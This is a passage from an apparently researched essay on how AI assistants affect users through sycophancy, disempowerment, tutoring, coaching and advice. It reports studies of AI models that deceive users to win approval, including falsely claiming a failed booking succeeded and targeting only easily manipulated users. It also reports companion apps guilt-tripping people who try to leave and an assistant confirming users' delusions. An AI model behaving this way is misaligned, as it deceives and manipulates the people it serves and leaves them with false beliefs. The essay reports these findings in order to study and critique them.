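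The protests also affected the company's incentives. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Flattery, feedback and goodbyes

Too much changed at once in April 2025 for the episode to show what sycophancy does to people. Cheng and colleagues tested this experimentally in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They then had people consider disputes with others, including real ones from their own lives, with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI.

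People who received the sycophantic answers became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Training an AI on such ratings would reward the answers that made people less willing to reconcile. However, the experiments measured what people intended to do, and some may have apologised later anyway.

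In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking travel. Some models learned to manipulate or deceive users to get it, for instance by claiming that a booking had gone through when it had failed. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to recognise them and behave badly only towards them. A company that tested such a model on typical users would find little wrong. Real users are less predictable than simulated ones, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

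In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform cannot tell when the user's reflective self has had enough. A companion app, which offers an AI friend or partner to talk to, often can, because the user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and found that the apps answered more than a third of them with a manipulative reply, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something they would miss.

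In follow-up experiments, these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so they may not be good for business in the long run. A team that measured only conversation length would miss this.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

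Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm of this kind in ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic. Their definition of situational disempowerment has three parts, each a matter of degree. A person is disempowered if:

1. they have a false picture of the world;
2. they make value judgements that are not authentically their own; or
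3. they act in ways that do not fit what they value.

One example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure them into putting economic needs above conservation when that is not what they believe. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates their position, which they send because they are short of time. Someone who uses an assistant to write reports runs a similar risk whenever they send a draft without checking what it commits them to.

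Transcripts seldom reveal what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has this potential when the assistant could distort the user's beliefs, or when the user hands over moral judgements or decisions that depend on the user's own values. Patients give doctors this kind of power too, and whether it harms them depends on how the doctor uses it.

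The researchers analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That still allows for considerable error on a four-level scale, and the paper describes its results as a broad picture, not precise estimates.

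Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. At a rate of 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

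Claude distorted users' beliefs mainly by agreeing with them, and much less often by making things up. Some users described elaborate plots against them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". Others asked what to say to a romantic interest, and Claude wrote complete messages for them, sometimes with instructions about when to send them. Users generally invited this by asking Claude what to do or who was right, and they rarely pushed back on the answer.

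Fewer conversations showed signs that the harm had actually happened. Users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their values in 0.018%. Some who had sent messages that Claude wrote came back to say "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following an assistant's advice will not return to say so.

### Do people approve of being disempowered?

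Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Even conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false were rated above average.

Conversations in which users had acted against their values received ratings well below average. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, which made low ratings almost certain. The ratings also came only from users who chose to give them, and each covered a whole conversation. The same users might have liked a more challenging answer just as much.

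Training also depends on more than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the researchers tested a preference model, which is another name for the reward model in approval training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers created 360 artificial conversations in which a user invited a disempowering reply, and generated 32 answers to each. They then used the preference model to select the best answer from increasingly large groups, which imitates increasingly strong training. The share of disempowering answers selected hardly changed as the groups grew, which suggests that the preference model neither favoured nor opposed them much.

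This is better news than the thumbs data, since it suggests that training against this preference model would not make the problem much worse, though it would not do much to fix it either. The AI that judged the answers sometimes classified the same advice differently depending on whether the assistant had added a phrase like "but you know best", though such a phrase may make little difference to what the user does.

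Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations for the high ratings. Short-term approval may be a poor guide to long-term interests, and many people may have a robust desire to defer. They do not treat deference as harmful in itself, because adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over them. In their view, deference disempowers people only if it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that don't fit their own values.

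A desire to defer could plausibly explain why someone gives a thumbs up to an assistant that tells them what to text their sister. They may know exactly what decision they are handing over and be glad not to make it. This explanation is much less convincing for someone whose assistant has agreed that the neighbours are spying on them. That person wants the truth and believes they have found it, so their thumbs up is evidence only that the distortion convinced them. Ratings alone cannot distinguish these two users. A researcher would have to ask people later, once they knew the facts, whether they were still happy to have deferred.

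### Approval can mislead without growth being the answer

If approval is a poor target, companies need a better one, but it need not be growth. The studies identify failures by other standards. Kleinberg and colleagues use what people value on reflection, Allcott and colleagues use the amount of time people would have chosen in advance, and Cheng and colleagues use willingness to mend a relationship. None of them tests people on a task without the product to see whether they have improved at it. A feed of nothing but football highlights could match what someone values on reflection without helping them grow.

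Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill is not necessarily disempowering. A sailor who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars may still see the world accurately and act on their own values. On this definition, forgetting how to write reports is disempowering only if writing them is part of how a person understands their work or decides what they think. This definition is closer to the autonomy account than to perfectionism.

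Many of the failures also have narrower remedies that don't require a company to decide which abilities its users should develop. An assistant can stop flattering people, and OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process after the April update. A companion app can let people leave when they say goodbye, and a feed can offer time limits.

The evidence weakens one argument for always supplying finished work, which is that users rate it highly and keep coming back. The report-writer may give every draft a thumbs up because they need drafts, or because they are no longer sure they could manage without them. But an honest, accurate fortieth draft, written without flattery for someone who checks it and agrees with every word, would avoid every failure in these studies, even if the reader could not have written it.

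## What tutoring systems show about holding back the answer

Tutoring is the clearest test of whether an assistant should hold back what a user asks for, because schools hold exams every term to test what pupils can do without one, while employers seldom test this. A pupil stuck on an equation wants the answer, but the answer itself has no value, because the teacher who set the problem already knows it. The pupil's goal, or at least the school's, is for the pupil to be able to solve equations.

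### The assistance dilemma

In 2007, the learning scientists Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven described the "assistance dilemma", the problem of when a tutor should give or withhold information. A tutor who explains everything leaves the pupil with nothing to work out, but one who explains too little may leave the pupil guessing, practising a mistake or giving up. Neither approach is best for everyone, because beginners often learn more by studying a worked solution than by struggling with the problem, while the same solution may teach very little to someone who can nearly solve it already.

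*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws on psychological research into "desirable difficulties", which are conditions that make practice feel harder but often make the learning last longer, such as recalling a fact instead of rereading it. How well people do during practice is therefore a poor guide to how much they are learning, and an assistant that removes the effort may help them do better in practice but learn less.

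But difficulty only helps if the learner can overcome it. Fan cites a semester-long trial with 329 students, in which those who received only prompts to reflect were much less likely to revise their work than those who were told what to change. Combining the two kinds of feedback led to the most revision.

Good tutors deal with the dilemma by scaffolding, which means giving temporary help and reducing it as the learner improves. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term in 1976, in a study of small children learning to build a wooden pyramid. Software engineers automated the idea long before chatbots existed. A typical tutoring program works like this:

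1. It sets a problem and checks each step the learner takes.
2. After each step, it updates its estimate of p, the probability that the learner has mastered the skill.
3. If the learner gets stuck, it starts with a mild hint, such as asking what they could do to both sides of the equation. If that fails, it states the rule, and only then does it give the step.
4. As p rises, it offers fewer hints and worked examples. If p falls, it offers more.
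5. When p passes a threshold, often 0.95, it moves on to another skill.

Many programs estimate p, the chance that a learner has a skill, with a method that Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1995. The method allows for a chance s that a learner with the skill slips up, a chance g that a learner without it guesses correctly, and a chance t that a learner acquires it at each step. After a correct step, the program first calculates p′ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]. It then allows for learning by raising the estimate to p′ + (1 − p′)t.

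Suppose s is 0.1, g and t are both 0.2, and p starts at 0.4. One correct step raises p to 0.80 and a second raises it to 0.96, so the program moves on. A wrong first step would lower p to 0.26. Programs usually count a step completed with a hint as wrong, because the learner might not have managed it alone.

In a 2011 review, Kurt VanLehn found that tutoring programs that responded to each step of a student's work were almost as effective as human tutors. Compared with no tutoring, the programs raised scores by 0.76 standard deviations and the human tutors by 0.79. For scale, a gain of about 0.25 standard deviations moves an average student to roughly the 60th percentile. However, each program covered a narrow subject, and pupils often clicked through the hints until they reached the answer. A chatbot can discuss almost any subject, but pupils can get the answer just by asking for it.

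### Answers against hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on holding back answers, in which nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students practised maths in one of three ways. One group used GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but included teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only traditional resources such as textbooks. All three then took an exam without AI.

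Compared with the control group, GPT Base users scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in the exam. GPT Tutor users scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. Judged by practice scores alone, both tools would have looked successful. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that GPT Base users copied wrong answers without understanding them, and that students' sense of how much they had learned did not match their results.

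This experiment is good evidence that giving students answers through a chatbot can harm learning, but much weaker evidence that hints help people grow. Students who got hints did no better in the exam than students who had no AI. GPT Tutor also had the teachers' input, which probably made it more accurate, so part of the difference between the two chatbots may come from the other chatbot's wrong answers rather than from holding answers back.

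Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six experiments, including the Turkish one, that randomly assigned learners to use the same tool in different ways. The methods ranged from tutors that withheld answers to a requirement to take notes. In four of the six, steering learners towards doing more of the thinking raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, it made no clear difference. One of those two used written guidance, which led learners to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores.

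Contractor and Reyes also ran their own experiment, which shows that an ordinary chatbot doesn't always harm learning. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, those students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others. A week later they were still 0.21 ahead, although that estimate is less certain.

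Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things, but about 9% only had it do the work. Graders rated this group's first essays 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but the essays the group wrote a week later without AI were no better than the control group's. The group had only about six people, and they chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed from the other students in other ways.

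Contractor and Reyes explain the pattern with a simple model. When a student asks AI for explanations, the student learns more from each minute of reading. When AI writes the essay, the student's own effort no longer improves the grade, so the student puts in less. But the experiment held study time fixed, and students in a computer lab had little else to do. With homework, many would probably use AI to finish early, and the gain could disappear.

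*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports a similar split. About 27% of participants said they had used the AI for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. Most of the rest had asked for answers. On later problems without AI, those who had asked for answers solved fewer and skipped more than everyone else. They were also the only group that did worse than on their own pretest, so lower starting ability can't fully explain the result. However, they may also have been less motivated.

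### Tutors built for a course

In the Turkish experiment, the hint-giving tutor only avoided harm, but some carefully prepared tutors have done better. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested one with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student took one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in a class where students solved problems together and the lecturer gave feedback. The tutor used the same activities as the class, along with the lecturer's feedback notes. According to KQED, it was instructed to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

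Students learned more than twice as much with the AI tutor as in a class, an advantage of between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations. But they took the tests immediately after each lesson, so the results don't show how much they remembered a month later. The experiment also didn't compare the tutor with a chatbot that answered freely, so although it shows that a well-prepared AI tutor can teach, it doesn't show how much of the tutor's success came from making students try first.

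*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. When pupils got a question wrong on Eedi, a maths platform, they received a pre-written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM in which a person checked every message before it was sent. They then answered the first question on a new topic correctly 56.2% of the time after a hint, 60.7% after a human tutor and 66.2% after LearnLM. The difference between LearnLM and the human tutors could be chance, because the plausible range runs from LearnLM being 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

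The human tutors sent about three quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged. The most common reason for editing one was pace, because LearnLM kept sending questions after pupils had lost patience. One tutor described it prompting a child to explore an already correct answer further when the child just wanted to leave. The tutors in this trial could decide when the questions should stop, but an assistant working alone has to make that decision itself.

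AI can also help human tutors hold back answers. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) describes a trial, with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, of an AI tool that suggests what a tutor might say next. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic of a lesson. These tutors asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year, but the estimated gain in end-of-year test scores was only 0.024 standard deviations.

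Two large, term-long trials in which students could use a tutor as they liked had opposite results. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland, where the researchers randomly chose which instructors would add an AI tutor to their course websites. Final grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower in courses with the tutor, and 0.37 lower when the researchers compared only sections of the same course. In the same-course comparison, participation in online activities such as discussions and quizzes was 0.90 standard deviations lower with the tutor.

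About 74% of students' requests to the Maryland tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. Students may have used the tutor instead of doing activities they would have learned from. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found the opposite with 7,200 students. They encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, then randomly assigned each class to start using them immediately or a term later. The instructors built practice tutors, coaches that asked questions, and role-plays with simulated clients. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations.

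Most of these instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, which may be why their tools worked. Li and colleagues think the instructors' knowledge of their students mattered more. The trial was too small to separate the effects of different designs, and instructors who rethink a course to include a new tool may also teach it better.

The students in this trial learned more, but their course evaluations did not detectably change. A university that relied on those evaluations would not have noticed the improvement.

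### The learning modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The report-writer has no instructor to design a tool for them. The closest substitute is a learning mode, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added to their assistants in 2025. Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025) reported that OpenAI launched study mode to help students "learn something — not just finish something". *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes study mode as asking questions and giving hints one step at a time. Gemini's Guided Learning explains ideas gradually and checks that the user has understood. Claude's learning mode also tries to draw out the user's own reasoning with questions.

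These modes are a narrow kind of coach mode that students can easily avoid. Students can switch study mode off mid-conversation, and at launch OpenAI gave parents and teachers no way to lock it on. Students who want a quick answer can also open a new chat.

Sometimes they can get the answer without switching. *TeachLM* (2025) describes a hands-on test of all three modes, in which ChatGPT still gave away answers "with minimal prompting". All three wrote too much, and Claude asked a lot of questions at once. Those were early versions, but making a model hold back is still difficult. Study mode consists mainly of written instructions to ChatGPT's usual model, and *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) reports that instructions alone do not reliably stop a model from giving the answer to a student who presses for it. The paper's solution was to add a supervising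 layer and to keep measuring and correcting its failures. An instructor in Li and colleagues' trial had a similar problem, and rewrote a prompt several times while the AI "kept giving out details".

A stricter mode isn't necessarily better, because students may abandon a tutor that never gives the answer. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* leaves measuring how much friction they will tolerate to future research. In *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026), the education reporter Jill Barshay describes the "five-percent problem", a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use educational software as much as its makers recommend. She gives the example of Goblins, an AI maths tutor available to 6,000 pupils in Arizona. Half of them solved at least two problems a week with it, which is unusually good, but only 6% used it for half an hour a week.

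Two trials published in 2026 tested learning modes with students. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes one with more than 300 college students preparing for exams. Some could use study mode, while the rest used online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience.

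*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of Guided Learning with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half of the 48 classrooms used it in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. They set the goals, put pupils in pairs to work with Gemini, and led a discussion afterwards. Maths scores in these classrooms rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the others. Pupils tried to get direct answers in only 5% of conversations. Those who were already good at maths gained more, so the lessons may have widened the gap between stronger and weaker pupils.

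The companies that make the learning modes ran both trials, which show that some students learn more with a learning mode than without AI. Neither trial compared a learning mode with the same chatbot in its normal setting. A user deciding whether to switch the mode on needs to know whether it helps more than asking ChatGPT to explain, which Contractor and Reyes found can also help. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* describes a planned comparison between its tutor and a version that explains freely, with a test two weeks later, to isolate the effect of withholding.

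### From students to working adults

In the experiment closest to the report-writer's situation, described in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) paid 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the control group had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

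Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it take over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
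| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so the table can't show which method teaches best. But the two people with the highest average let the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code. Getting finished work may not prevent learning if the user then studies it. The report-writer could send the draft on time and ask the assistant the next morning why it put the conclusion first.

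Other studies of working adults have had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite one in which an AI drafting assistant helped senior patent lawyers do better work later without it, but did not help junior ones. The senior lawyers may have known enough to see what was good about a draft. In another study they cite, adults with less education kept some of their improvement on a later task without AI. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations. The AI gave feedback on their attempts rather than giving or withholding answers.

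Fan also distinguishes between using a skill and forming one. A manager who has written reports for twenty years and delegates the next one is mostly using a skill they already have. A trainee who delegates the same report may miss the practice that would have taught them to write it. Most of the experiments involve people who are still learning and last from an hour to a term, so they provide little evidence of how fast the manager's skill would fade.

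Students are also in a different position from adults at work. An adult who asks an assistant for a document has not agreed to a curriculum or a test. A university student has enrolled to learn, a teacher has chosen what they should learn, and an exam will test whether they have. Most school pupils haven't chosen to be there, but parents and teachers have an authority over children that no software company has over an adult.

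The finished work also matters more to someone whose boss is waiting for a report than to a pupil, who can leave an exercise question blank without harming anyone. And a maths tutor knows which skill the pupil is supposed to be practising, while a general-purpose assistant would have to guess whether the user would rather get better at writing, get better at checking drafts, or finish work by six.

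The experiments can therefore justify warning adults about what they may lose, but not refusing to help them. Many people may need that warning. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who had not had AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, but the real effect was 3.9. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed 3.0, so experience seems to help, although it did not prevent the Turkish students from misjudging what they had learned.

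## What coaching and personal advice achieve

Schools can make pupils practise, but adults who want to get better at something have to arrange their own practice, and some hire a coach. Coaches question and challenge their clients, who pay them and can leave at any time. Coaching is therefore a closer model than tutoring for an assistant that helps its users grow.

An adviser tells someone who wants to write better what to do, such as putting the conclusion first. A coach asks what they want to be able to do and by when, questions the answer, and gets them to commit to a step before the next meeting, where the two review what happened. De Haan and Nilsson (2023), in *What Can We Know about the Effectiveness of Coaching?*, define coaching as a series of one-to-one conversations between an independent professional and a healthy adult, led by the client and aimed at a goal. They leave out health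 coaching and mentoring because the helper in those fields mostly directs the process. *The effectiveness of workplace coaching* adds that the coach and client set the goals together, within a formal agreement.

### Motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing, which comes from addiction treatment, is probably the best worked-out method of challenging people without telling them what to do. The psychologist William Miller introduced it in 1983 and developed it with Stephen Rollnick. In the 1980s, American clinics often confronted drinkers about their "denial". Miller knew little about alcoholism when he first worked on a ward, so he mostly listened, and found the patients open and well aware of the damage their drinking did. He came to think that much of the resistance other clinicians complained about was a reaction to how they talked to patients.

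*Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rollnick, 2013) starts from the observation that people are often ambivalent about change. Most smokers, for example, know they ought to stop but also want to smoke. A helper who sees someone going wrong feels an urge to put them right, which Miller and Rollnick call the righting reflex. But when the helper argues for change, the ambivalent person tends to answer "yes, but" and argue against it. People also tend to believe what they hear themselves say, so the exchange may leave them less willing to change.

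Miller and Rollnick suggest an exercise to try with a friend. You pick a change you have been putting off, and the friend explains why you must make it and how. Miller and Rollnick estimate that about one person in 20 finds this helpful, while most feel annoyed, defensive or powerless. The friend then asks why you would want to make the change, how you might succeed, what your three best reasons are, and how important it is to you. Finally, the friend sums up your answers and asks what you think you'll do. Miller and Rollnick report that people usually say this leaves them feeling understood and hopeful, but they base this on running the exercise in many countries, not on a trial.

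An assistant that answered a request for a draft with a paragraph on the value of practice would be giving in to the righting reflex. Motivational interviewing has four stages, which might go like this with the report-writer once the urgent report is out of the way:

1. **Engaging.** The assistant listens without judging. If the person says they are sick of writing reports at the last minute, it doesn't reply with a tip.
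2. **Focusing.** They agree on what to talk about. NEJM's *Motivational Interviewing* (2023) recommends asking what the person wants to discuss, saying what you would like to raise, and then checking that they agree. The person might say that the real problem is their boss's deadlines.
3. **Evoking.** The assistant asks for the person's own reasons and reflects them back. A reflection is a guess at what someone means, which they can correct. In an example from SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government manual, a client says they drink because they are lonely. The counsellor suggests that they find it hard to make friends, and tries another guess if that is wrong.
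4. **Planning.** Once the person wants to change, they work out how. They might decide to write the first paragraph of Friday's report themselves.

The manual recommends following each open question with at least two reflections. A similar rule might have helped LearnLM, Google's AI tutor, which kept asking pupils questions after they had lost patience.

Miller counts more than 1,000 controlled trials of motivational interviewing in *About Motivational Interviewing*. *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* describes its effects on substance abuse as small to moderate and variable. Someone who wants to write better has a much milder problem than addiction, and the method may help them less if they lack skill rather than motivation.

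### Whether the method is itself a way of steering people

Miller and Rollnick remark that any successful salesperson knows to let the other person voice the reasons. Miller also writes that a counsellor can turn a client's motivation up or down like the volume on a radio. Critics can fairly call this steering. SAMHSA tells counsellors that their main goal is to evoke "change talk" (statements in favour of changing) and to avoid reinforcing "sustain talk" (statements in favour of staying the same). It describes reflective listening as a way to reinforce change talk selectively. Miller and Rollnick's exercise includes no questions about reasons to stay the same. A client who thinks the counsellor is only listening may not notice which remarks the counsellor follows up and which they drop.

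The usual defence is that the client chooses the direction. According to the manual, something is not a goal "until the client says so", and the client's needs come before those of the counsellor or the organisation. This is convincing when someone has come to a clinic to stop drinking, but less convincing when someone is on probation or sees no reason to change. Miller and Rollnick write that developing ambivalence would be a step forward for such people, so the helper has a goal before the client does. A helper who creates doubt in a contented person is trying to change that person's ends, as a strong paternalist does, though by gentler means.

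The method therefore suits the report-writer, who brought up the spring goal themselves, better than a user who has never shown interest in writing, because asking for someone's three best reasons to write their own reports assumes that they have some. With either user, an assistant could be more open than the technique requires by saying that it is going to ask about reasons for practising, explaining why, and also asking for the reasons against.

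Asking users for reasons both for and against changing might make the method less effective. SAMHSA reports that clients who voice more reasons for staying the same tend to do worse in treatment. But that may only mean that people who don't want to change say so and then don't change. If so, asking for both sides would do little to make the method less effective.

### Trials of human coaches

De Haan and Nilsson combined 36 randomised trials of workplace, executive and life coaching, with 2,528 participants in 39 separate samples. On average, coached people did 0.59 standard deviations better than control groups, enough to move an average person to about the 72nd percentile. The results varied a lot, however. A new trial's true effect would probably fall between −0.19 and 1.38, a range that includes no effect and slight harm.

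The effect also depends on who measures it:

| How the trials measured the outcome | Samples | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients rated themselves | 27 | 0.62 | 0.46 to 0.78 |
| Other people, such as colleagues, rated them | 8 | 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.43 |
| Objective measures | 8 | 0.89 | 0.25 to 1.53 |

De Haan and Nilsson think a single trial inflated the figure for objective measures. In that trial, nurses' own managers coached them, and the effect was very large, at 2.41. The largest trial, in which driving instructors coached 163 people and researchers tracked insurance claims and convictions, found an effect of 0.04.

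There are signs of publication bias too. Four fifths of the trials had fewer than 100 participants, and the less precise trials tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if small trials with disappointing results often went unpublished. When de Haan and Nilsson applied a standard correction, the average fell to 0.32, close to the 0.29 for ratings by other people. But the correction doesn't adjust for clients who overrate their own progress, and the 0.29 isn't corrected for publication bias, so the improvement that other people can see may be smaller than either figure.

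The number of sessions, which ranged from one to 16, had no clear effect overall. But when clients rated themselves, more sessions were associated with bigger gains. Some clients may have improved in ways that only they could see, or people who have spent longer with a coach may simply feel that they have changed more. A company that asked daily users of an assistant whether they had grown could get flattering answers for the second reason.

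Few of these trials come close to testing growth. In one that does, experienced surgeons coached nine trainees in weight-loss surgery. Assessors who scored videos of the trainees' work rated them 1.21 standard deviations higher than nine trainees who had no coaching. But the coaches were also experts in the surgery, so the trainees probably learned from being taught as well as from being questioned.

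### Chatbots that coach

*Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) compared human coaches with Vici, a scripted chatbot that predates modern language models. Students at a British business school each chose two goals and rated their progress eight times over ten months. Vici asked whether a goal was important and realistic, helped the student commit to actions, and later asked how they had gone. Each score was, in effect, how far the student had succeeded multiplied by how hard the goal was. Final scores averaged 41.1 with Vici and 41.2 with human coaches, compared with 35.0 and 37.7 in the two control groups.

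This comparison used two separate trials, the first from 2017 to 2018 and the second from 2019 to 2020, so students were not randomly assigned to Vici or a human coach. The human coaching had also ended three months before the final rating, while Vici was still available. And only 56% of the students with Vici completed every survey, compared with 90% of those with human coaches, so the Vici students who did may have been the more motivated ones. Still, Terblanche and colleagues plausibly suggest that such a simple program did well because it reliably asked about progress.

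In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) tested a more capable coach. They asked 517 working adults in Britain and the United States to set three career goals. One group talked for about 22 minutes to Leon, a coach built on Anthropic's Claude. Another answered written questions on similar topics for at least 20 minutes, and a third only typed in their goals. The researchers analysed ratings from the 323 people who returned two weeks later and passed the attention checks.

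On a seven-point scale, average progress was 3.45 for people who used Leon, 3.34 for those who answered the written questions and 3.02 for those who had no help. People who used Leon made clearly more progress than those who had no help, by 0.33 standard deviations, but the difference between Leon and the written questions could easily be chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from spending 20 minutes thinking about one's goals, which people can do without AI.

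People who talked to Leon felt more accountable for their goals than those who filled in the questionnaire, and people who felt more accountable tended to make more progress. Schimpf and colleagues consider this Leon's clearest contribution. Leon did not make people's goals feel more like their own, on a measure from self-determination theory, perhaps because everyone had chosen their own goals. Feeling accountable to a chatbot could help the report-writer keep a promise to practise, but a company could also use that feeling to bring people back to an app they would rather leave.

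*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 543 people on a goal-setting chatbot. Letting the chatbot offer suggestions had no effect on the main measures of people's goals. This weakly supports coaches' habit of letting clients come up with their own ideas.

Other recent trials have lasted a little longer than two weeks. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a four-week randomised field study of Bloom, an exercise app whose coach uses motivational interviewing. The study involved 54 people and compared the app with a version that had no language model. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) followed American college students for six weeks in a randomised trial of Flourish, an app with an AI wellbeing coach. The trial measured emotional, social and overall wellbeing, but not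 what students could do without the app. The ten-month trial with Vici is still the longest of these, but Vici's technology is now obsolete.

### Advice that people follow

Most people who discuss their lives with an assistant have not asked for a coach. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial of ordinary advice at the UK AI Security Institute. In the trial, 2,302 people, chosen to represent the British population, talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. The researchers contacted everyone again two to three weeks later.

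By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Giving the chatbot access to personal information about the user raised this figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. The control group had talked about hobbies, but the chatbot gave them advice too, and 59.5% said they had followed it. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice.

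The advice did little for participants' wellbeing. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up, the two groups did not differ, and both were roughly back where they had started. People who followed the advice were doing better than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed it may have been more motivated from the start, or more inclined to give the researchers good news.

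Twenty minutes is a short time to improve anyone's life, and general wellbeing is an imprecise measure of whether career advice helped. The trial also relied on people's own reports of what they had done, and did not test whether they had become better at solving such problems. But it suggests that an assistant can influence people without withholding anything. If most people act on a suggestion after one conversation, a company that wants its users to practise writing can start by having its assistant suggest it, and has good reason to be careful about what else the assistant suggests.

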